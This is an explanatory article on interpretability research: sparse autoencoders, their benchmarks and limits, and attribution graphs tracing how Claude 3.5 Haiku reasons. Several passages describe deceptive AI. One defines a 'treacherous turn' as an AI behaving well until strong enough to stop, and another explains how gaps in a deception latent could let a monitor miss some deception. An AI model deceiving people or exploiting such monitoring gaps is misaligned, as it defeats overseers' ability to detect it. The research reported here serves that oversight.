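Short labels can also sound more alarming than the texts that activate a latent. The researchers labelled one latent "treacherous turns", an AI safety term for an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. The texts that activated it most included complaints about companies that add advertisements once they dominate a market. When people asked Claude about itself, the active latents included one for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Templeton and colleagues warn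 that this does not imply malicious goals. For example, a model could use such a latent when saying that it is not a threat.

The example texts may also differ from the text the model normally processes. The examples for Claude 3 Sonnet came from public text collections and included none of the conversations used to train Claude as an assistant, so they might not show what a latent does in a chat.

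### Shrinkage and other ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty makes latents activate systematically too weakly, which is called shrinkage. Suppose the correct strength of a latent is 2 and λ is 0.4. At a strength of f, the loss is (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1.8 because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small added error. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs, regardless of dictionary size.

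Later designs separate the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of their strengths. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't need an L1 penalty, which would shrink the remaining values. But K is the same for every token, however simple or complicated the context.

BatchTopK removes this restriction by applying the limit to a whole batch of activations. Suppose K is 2, and two activations have latents of strength (5, 4, 3) and (1, 0.2, 0.1). TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 1 and 0.2 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall: 5, 4, 3 and 1. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison between activations, so a latent's strength does not depend on which other texts are in the batch.

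JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it turns 0.3 into 0 and leaves 2 unchanged. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would also turn 0.3 into 0, but it would lower 2 to 1.5. The training penalty depends on how many latents are active, not on how strongly they activate. McDougall and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it had balanced accuracy and sparsity slightly better than other designs in earlier results. They also penalised latents for being active too often, which eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

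### Feature splitting and feature absorption

In a larger dictionary, one broad latent may become several narrower ones, as the San Francisco latent did. This is called feature splitting. In the one-layer model, a dictionary with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three: one responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

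The split revealed distinctions the researchers had not thought to look for. But the number of latents for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary, so there may be no single correct list of a model's features. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary serves as a summary of a larger one. Related latents tend to have similar directions. For example, the latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent included ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco.

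Feature absorption is more misleading, because it leaves a gap in a latent that otherwise looks correct. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "animal" and (0, 1) for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals, so a text about a dog gives (1, 1). As in the earlier calculation, one latent along (0.71, 0.71) gives a lower loss than two separate ones. The SAE may therefore learn a "dog" latent that already includes "animal", and an "animal" latent that is active for every animal except dogs.

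The texts that activate the "animal" latent are all about animals, so reading them would not reveal the gap. If a latent for deception had a similar gap, a monitor based on it could consistently miss one kind of deception.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address this with a series of nested dictionaries. The first thousand latents might have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first four thousand, then all of them. If "animal" is in the smallest group and "dog" is not, the "animal" latent has to be active for dogs too, or the smallest group will reconstruct those activations badly. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* says this training helps SAEs find more useful concepts and resolves flaws. McDougall and colleagues, who used it for their own SAEs, still list as an open question whether it resolves feature splitting.

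### The unexplained remainder

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations. The unexplained remainder could contain rare features that the dictionary is too small to include, or features that do not correspond to single directions. Researchers leave this remainder in place when they clamp a latent, so the model can still use it, but a researcher who reads only the latents won't see it.

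The share of variance explained does not show how much the unexplained part matters to the model. McDougall and colleagues also replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse its predictions became. SAEs on the residual stream consistently worsened predictions more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although the unexplained share of variance was roughly the same. For a few SAEs, the researchers added a short final stage of training that also penalised changes in the model's predictions. This encourages the SAE to preserve information that affects the output, even if that information accounts for little of the variance.

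### Gemma Scope 2

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, and outside researchers cannot run the ones trained on Claude because its weights are private. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of SAEs and transcoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The SAEs cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, and each has up to about a million latents. Transcoders are related networks that approximate an MLP's computation.

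McDougall and colleagues also made a version of each SAE for the chat model by continuing to train the base model's SAE on conversations in which Gemma had written the answers. This reduces the kind of mismatch found in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, where the SAEs' training data contained no such conversations. Google DeepMind's online demonstration, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), focuses on safety-related latents in the largest chat model.

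There is still no agreed measure of a good SAE. In Gemma Scope 2, larger dictionaries and more active latents improved the reconstruction of activations but had little effect on automated interpretability scores. Google DeepMind's team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues are likewise more interested in using SAEs to investigate strange model behaviour than in designing new kinds of SAE.

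### One set of latents for a whole turn

An SAE normally produces a separate set of active latents for each token. If 50 are active on each of the 200 tokens in an answer, a researcher has 10,000 values to examine, many of them about grammar or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a turn-averaged SAE, which averages the residual stream over all tokens in one user or assistant message and encodes only that average. This leaves about 50 values to examine.

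Der, Kamath and Thompson trained an ordinary SAE and a turn-averaged SAE on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The strongest latents in the ordinary SAE related to digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent in the turn-averaged SAE related to wrong answers in number puzzles.

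Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two methods on a larger set of messages. It picked the right message out of ten 74% of the time using the turn-averaged SAE's latents and 95% of the time using the ordinary SAE's latents, which often contained specific words from the message. But when it judged which set of latents described the message more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged set 77% of the time.

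The two methods may therefore suit different stages of an investigation. A turn-averaged SAE can help a researcher find a message worth examining. Averaging discards the order of events, so the researcher then needs the ordinary latents to see where in the message something happened. Anthropic calls the work preliminary, and a language model judged both comparisons.

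## How sparse autoencoders fare against simpler methods

An SAE takes far more computation to train than a linear probe or a steering vector because it has to learn thousands or millions of directions instead of one. In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with these simpler methods on tasks the simpler methods could already do, and the simpler methods usually did better.

### Detecting a known concept

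In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from an attempt to detect harmful intent with SAEs. Linear probes trained directly on activations did better on new data than probes trained on SAE latents.

There had been some reason to expect probes on sparse autoencoder latents to generalize better than ordinary linear probes. If all the harmful requests in a training set happened to be short, a linear probe could learn to detect short requests, and would then miss long harmful ones. A probe that can use only latents for weapons and fraud can't make this mistake.

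A probe on SAE latents loses whatever the SAE fails to capture. Suppose harmful requests have activations of (2, 1), harmless ones have activations of (2, −1), and the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0). The latent has a strength of 2 in both cases, so no probe on it can separate the two groups. A linear probe on the original activations, with weights (0, 1), separates them.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), looking at difficult conditions where the right dictionary might have helped most. Chanin reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) that probes on SAE latents still did worse than plain logistic regression when training examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. Apollo Research's deception probes, described earlier, followed the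 same pattern.

### Steering on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called AxBench to compare steering methods. A model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for travel advice, and the researchers try to make it include an unrelated concept in its response. They tested clamping an SAE latent, adding a difference of means, telling the model in the prompt to include the concept, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights.

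A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from Gemma 2 9B. With a latent for alcohol clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The ratings were 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. With a latent for China clamped, the model recommended Beijing when asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama. The concept was clearly present, but the answer ignored the instruction, so it scored 0.

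Prompting was much more effective than the other methods on AxBench, and SAEs also did worse than the difference of means. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The difference of means has no such advantage. Like clamping, it adds a direction to the activations, so its better result suggests that the SAE experiments used poorer directions or applied their directions badly.

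### What the reply to AxBench changed

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the SAEs had suffered from poor labels and settings. They kept AxBench's scoring but changed how they chose and used the latents:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Descriptions written by a language model | Tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange |
| Choice of latents | Ones that already had descriptions | The 50 best matches between a latent and a tag |
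| Steering strength | One value for all latents | A separate value for each latent |
| Sparsity of the SAEs | Lower | Higher, with about 10 latents active per token |

To match latents with tags, they treated each latent as a classifier. For example, they counted a post as being about baseball if the latent was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They compared these classifications with the tags, using a score that penalised false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, the penalty for a false alarm was about ten times that for a miss. They excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts, as well as latents that had little effect on the model's output.

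With these changes, SAE steering came close to AxBench's result for LoRA on several of the 11 Stack Exchange forums, but it stayed below prompting. On the concept rating alone, the gap to prompting mostly closed. When the researchers tested 100 random latents with their existing descriptions, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so AxBench's result for SAEs holds for latents used that way.

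Better labels accounted for only part of the improvement, since the selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions. The higher sparsity seemed to make little difference.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the LoRA score is for AxBench's original concepts, while the new SAE scores are for concepts chosen because a latent matched them well. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. The same procedure didn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Anyone who has hundreds of tagged posts can compute a difference of means from them without training an SAE.

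The judge also adds some uncertainty. In one case, a latent labelled "cavalry" made the model write about a horse, and the judge scored the answer 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students generally gave higher scores than the judge on some ratings, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

### Whether the latents belong to the model

An SAE that works poorly for detection and steering could still reveal what a model represents, but only if its latents reflect something the model has learned.

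Bricken and colleagues' test with shuffled weights suggested that SAE latents reflect what a model has learned. But SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers have since scored well on standard measures, including ones meant to test whether latents are interpretable.

These results are compatible. A random network still turns each token into its own vector, so a latent can activate only on "Monday". The label "the word Monday" would predict the latent's activity perfectly and earn a high score, although the network has learned nothing about weekdays. More generally, the input text may already contain many sparse features, and a random network may preserve much of that structure. Some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but you can't tell how many from an average score over many latents.

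Chanin reports that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) replaced SAEs' learned features with random ones and found that these baselines matched trained SAEs on automated interpretation, probing with a few latents and editing the model's behaviour.

Another test is whether training twice gives the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points, and the runs shared only about 30% of their latents. If SAEs found the single true set of features in a model, this share should be far higher.

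Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, examined whether more data helps. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A latent had a counterpart if both pairings chose the same partner. It was a strict match if both cosine similarities were also above 0.7. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

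| SAE design | Activations | Latents with a counterpart | Strict matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

A latent and its counterpart in the reference do not always respond to the same thing. In one pair with moderate similarity, the smaller run's latent responded to medical words, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both latents responded to comparative words, such as those followed by "than".

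The SAEs trained on little data rebuilt activations almost as well as the reference, and often did about as well on other tests. Two SAEs can therefore perform about equally well with largely different latents. The study compares amounts of data, so it doesn't show how closely two runs with 500 million activations each would agree. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a run on part of the data approaches the full run as the data grow, provided that there is only one best dictionary and training finds it. In practice, there may well be more than one.

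Latents that differ between runs can still reflect structure in the model. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that these unstable latents carry little of the information needed for reconstruction and fall into small subspaces that do recur. For instance, two SAEs could describe the plane that holds the circle of weekdays with different sets of directions. The plane would then be a property of the model, while the individual directions would depend on the SAE run.

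### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers who design better SAEs need a way to tell which one is better, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. Most use SAEBench, a collection of indirect tests from 2025. Besides reconstruction, it covers the following:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier can detect a concept using only a few latents |
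| Automated interpretation | How well a language model can predict from a latent's description whether a text activates it |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How far removing a few latents corrects a biased classifier, such as one trained on data where all doctors are men |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing a few latents damages the classifier for one profession but not those for others |
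| RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one attribute of a thing and leaves the rest alone |

SAEBench also has tests for feature absorption and for removing knowledge from a model.

Chanin checked these tests on artificial activations, for which the true features are known. Each activation is the sum of a subset of 16,384 fixed feature directions. Some features appear more often than others, and some can appear only if a broader one does, as "dog" implies "animal". Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, on these activations. He also included three deliberately broken SAEs (two with random weights and one with shuffled decoder directions) and an ideal one built from the true directions and strengths.

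The true quality of an SAE is then easy to compute. Chanin paired its directions one to one with the true ones and took the average cosine similarity. A good benchmark should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order. The table shows the rank correlation between each test and this measure, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the reverse order:

| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
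|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

These figures are for features common enough that the SAEs should have learned them. TPP agreed with true quality even better when Chanin used rare features the SAEs had no room for, which suggests TPP measures something else. SCR scored the ideal SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even at its standard setting of 10 latents. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse.

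The same two tests failed on a real model. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. TPP was also very noisy at some settings. Five runs with 50 latents on one unchanged SAE averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021, so the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.083 to tell them apart reliably from a single run of each.

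Sparse probing did better, especially a version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, based on Kantamneni and colleagues' study. But its scores can be too close to the maximum to distinguish SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE in the artificial test detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs.

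The artificial activations are sums of separate directions by design, so they leave out structures such as the weekday circle. They also can't be used for automated interpretation, on which random networks do well, or for RAVEL, because these need real text or a real model. Ghosh and colleagues give another reason for caution about automated interpretation scores. Training on a deliberately varied selection of activations gave better scores than training on a random selection in 79% of comparisons, but usually worse reconstruction.

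This mainly weakens claims that one SAE design is better than another. It has less effect on the comparisons with probes and prompting, because they measure success at a task directly.

### The case for neurons

The argument for SAEs began with polysemantic neurons. If neurons are readable after all, researchers could study them without training a second network. Some evidence suggests that they are. Arora and colleagues (2026) reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, meaning that describing what a model does takes about as few neurons as SAE features. Feucht and colleagues traced calendar arithmetic in Llama to 28 neurons. In the MIB benchmark, SAE features did no better than neurons at locating concepts.

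In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire made the much stronger claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most apparent polysemanticity comes from poor tools and from neurons that extend one idea in several directions. A neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, long a standard example of unrelated meanings, seems to detect V shapes. In a language model, a neuron for "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

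Cammarata started OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for each of the model's 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and Cammarata says 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. According to the Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, the estimate is about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity).

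With 500 neurons, chance would move the 70% figure by only about four percentage points either way. The definition of "one main meaning" matters far more. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. For example, "diy" and "do it yourself" clearly belong together, but "iy" and "do it yourself" are related only historically. The 2023 and 2026 measures also differ, and thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

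Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His other objection, reported by the Hindustan Times, is that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite different when a neuron for socks is also active, so the objection would apply even if every label were right.

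The technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more measured. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but, as with SAE latents, a label that is too broad can easily pass this test. In a harder test, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

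Even when only a small share of neurons is active, their number can be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models using the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Neurons also exist only inside the MLPs, so reading the residual stream still requires a method for finding directions.

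### Discovering unknown concepts

Defenders of SAEs reply that detection and steering are the wrong tests, because SAEs are meant to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as the three kinds of base64 in the one-layer model.

This defence holds against the results on harmful intent and most of AxBench, because the researchers chose the concept first in those experiments. The reply to AxBench is a bigger problem for it, because much of the improvement there came from matching latents to tags that people had already written. An investigator looking for something unknown has no such tags and has to rely on descriptions written by a language model, and random latents with those descriptions steered poorly.

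A latent that appears in only one training run may still point a researcher to something real, as long as a probe or an intervention confirms it. If a dictionary has no latent for deception, that is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, because another run might have produced one.

SAEs are also not the only way to look for unknown concepts. Neurons can be studied without labelled examples too, and they are fixed because they are part of the model. A fair test would be to plant an unusual behaviour in a model and compare how often investigators find its cause using SAEs, using neurons and by just talking to the model. Benchmarks that score individual latents can't show which method works best for this, because an SAE with many useless latents would still be valuable if a single latent led an investigator to a problem nobody had thought to test for.

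## Attribution graphs and how Claude answers a two-step question

A sparse autoencoder can show which concepts are active in a model, but not how one concept leads to another. An attribution graph adds these connections by drawing arrows between the features active on one prompt and to the model's output, showing how strongly each feature raised or lowered the others and the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024.

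Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. It could also have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data, which would produce the same output.

### Imitating an MLP layer

SAE latents are hard to connect because the model's MLPs lie between them. Suppose one SAE has a "Dallas" latent before an MLP, and another has a "Texas" latent after it. The MLP connects them through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the effect of "Dallas" on "Texas" depends on everything else in the activation.

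A transcoder is a small network that imitates the MLP itself. An SAE takes in an activation and rebuilds the same activation, whereas a transcoder takes in the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

f = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

predicted MLP output = W_dec f

As with an SAE, training rewards accurate predictions and penalises having many units active at once. Anthropic calls both these units and SAE latents features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed using transcoders to find circuits in 2024. A transcoder has a harder task than an SAE trained on the MLP's output, because it never receives the output it has to produce. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that transcoders were strictly worse than such SAEs in one comparison across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

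Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

predicted MLP output at layer L = sum of W_dec(k→L) f_k over all layers k up to L

Here f_k is the list of feature strengths at layer k, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix. This cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, as successive layers strengthened the same concept. The cross-layer transcoder needed Copenhagen features only in layer 1.

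The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

### The replacement model and its error terms

A replacement model substitutes the transcoder's predictions for every MLP output, and is only a rough copy of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer model on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. The two models agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of these prompts.

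To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy with error terms. If an MLP outputs (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.5, 1), the error term is (0.5, 0), and adding it to the prediction gives the MLP's actual output. They also freeze attention by recording how each head divided its attention in the original model and holding those shares fixed. They do the same for the scaling factors in layer normalisation.

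The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are the right ones. A transcoder that predicted nothing would also match, because the error terms would make up the entire difference.

### From linear effects to a readable graph

With attention and scaling frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The edge between them in the graph is

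edge = strength of the source feature × weight

where the weight measures how much one unit of the source adds to the target's input. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 2 and writes (0, 3) to the residual stream for each unit of strength, and a "Texas" feature reads the second number. The weight is 3, so the edge is 6. If the features are at different positions, and a head that copies the vector unchanged gives "Dallas" half of its attention, the edge is 3.

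A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. If the "Texas" feature receives 6 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and −0.5 from an error term, its total input is 6.5. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show what produced them.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. To find a node's influence on the output, they multiply the weights along each path between them and add up the results. For example, suppose "Austin" gets 0.3 of its input directly from "Texas" and 0.6 from "say Austin" features, which get half of theirs from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" is then 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller, while the share of the behaviour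 it explains falls by 20%.

Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so the researchers read example texts for each feature and group features that play a similar role on this prompt into supernodes. The "Texas" supernode, for instance, includes a feature for law and government in Texas, although the question isn't about law. The grouping is subjective, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could do it well enough.

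### From Dallas to Austin

The simplified graph for the Dallas prompt has these main connections:

- "Dallas" features, with some input from "state" features, activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital city.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin" features.
- "Dallas" features also activate "say Austin" features directly.

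Claude therefore appears to reason in two steps and use a shortcut at the same time. But the graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

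They then replaced "Texas" with another place. To find features for California, they made a graph for the same question about Oakland. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the California ones. Claude had given "Austin" a probability of 98%, and it now answered "Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports the same test with four other places:

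| Features added | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

General disruption would not produce the right capital five times, so later layers must be able to look up the capital of whichever place these features represent. The places that aren't US states needed four times the strength, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a question about a state.

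The swaps are weaker evidence about how much the shortcut matters, because the researchers set the "Texas" features to −2 times their original value, which goes well beyond removing them. "Austin" might have remained the more likely answer after a smaller change.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In another experiment, Claude was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before Claude had begun the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find that Claude chose the rhyme only on reaching the last word.

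The "rabbit" features at the line break also affected the words in between by activating features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line changed from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit".

The researchers also had the model write the whole second line 500 times under each condition. Suppressing the "rabbit" features lowered the share of lines ending in "rabbit" from 22% to 2%. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, 73% of the lines ended in "green". The model wrote lines that led up to the new word, such as one about a farmer and someone "so youthful and green".

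Steering toward "green" worked only at the line break, which supports the view that the model stores its choice there. When the researchers steered the model toward a chosen word in 25 random poems, it ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. This shows that later layers can use a planned word, but not how often the model chooses one by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

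*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders to study planning in the open Qwen-3 models and concludes that planning emerges in the larger ones. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the study counts a model as planning only if it represents a word before writing it and this representation affects whether it writes the word. The "rabbit" features meet both conditions. Researchers have since repeated the rhyme test on Claude Opus 4.6 using natural language autoencoders.

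### How much the graphs miss

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the rest is in the error terms. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, averaged across layers. How much this error affects a graph depends on the prompt. In one example made with a 10-million-feature transcoder, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through features, and the other 39% came from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from the tokens.

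Unusual text makes this worse. When Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms. The graph showed that refusal features were active, but not what had activated them.

A graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude made up an answer, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Finding out requires a second prompt that activates them, such as a question about an unknown person instead of Michael Jordan.

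Each graph explains one token of output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, and interpreting a single graph could take a researcher more than an hour. Findings from one graph are also hard to generalise to others. Ameisen and colleagues studied twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, so a circuit for saying "during" would differ from prompt to prompt.

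The weights between features apply in principle to every prompt, but many features that never occur together have large weights between them. These weights don't affect the model's behaviour, and they make it hard to find the ones that do.

### Paths the model may not take

A replacement model can match the original model's activations but compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same small change in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of arrows in the graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

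Training may push cross-layer transcoders to learn shortcuts that the model doesn't use. Suppose layer 5 always turns concept A into B, and layer 10 always turns B into C. An accurate description needs one active feature for A and another for B. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single feature for A that writes B at layer 5 and C at layer 10. The sparsity penalty favours the single feature, although the resulting graph shows a direct path from A to C that doesn't exist in the model.

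*Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* demonstrates this problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. The direct path from Dallas to "say Austin" could be an artefact of this kind. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger because the swaps changed Claude's own answers.

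Lindsey and colleagues hold the layers they intervene on at fixed values, so features in those layers are bound to change as the graph predicts. This limits the interventions as a test of the graph, so the researchers treat the effect on the model's output as the most important test.

### Explaining attention

Because the researchers freeze attention, their graphs show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after an earlier "Aunt". Activation patching could reveal this.

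The gap matters more when a task depends mainly on what the model attends to. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that Claude answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how Claude knew that 1945 was correct.

Anthropic's researchers later proposed a remedy in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online publication on interpretability. Before a head turns its scores into shares of attention, each score depends on two activations: one at the position that is looking (the query) and one at the position it might look at (the key). If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

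score = sum of q_i · M k_j over all pairs i, j

Here q_i and k_j are the parts of the two activations that come from each feature, and M is a matrix of the head's weights. Suppose the query has an "Aunt" feature, the key has a "comes after Aunt" feature, and this pair contributes 5 to a total score of 5.5, or nearly all of it. The method also tracks which heads carried each edge of the graph. But with 100 features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs to examine, and several heads may carry the same edge.

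Another approach is to replace the attention heads too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains a larger set of sparsely active heads to imitate the original ones. In a two-layer model, these heads and transcoders together gave a clear graph for the kind of repetition in the "Aunt Sally" example. The model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour, so this result doesn't establish that the approach works on a model like Claude.

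### Open tools and other models

Outside researchers can make these graphs for open models. The free library *circuit-tracer* computes and displays a graph, and lets users test it by changing features. The library needs a trained transcoder, and the software in *CLT-Forge* (2026) can train cross-layer ones. Researchers can also build graphs from separate transcoders for each layer or from the model's own neurons, though neurons scored much worse than transcoders in Ameisen and colleagues' comparisons.

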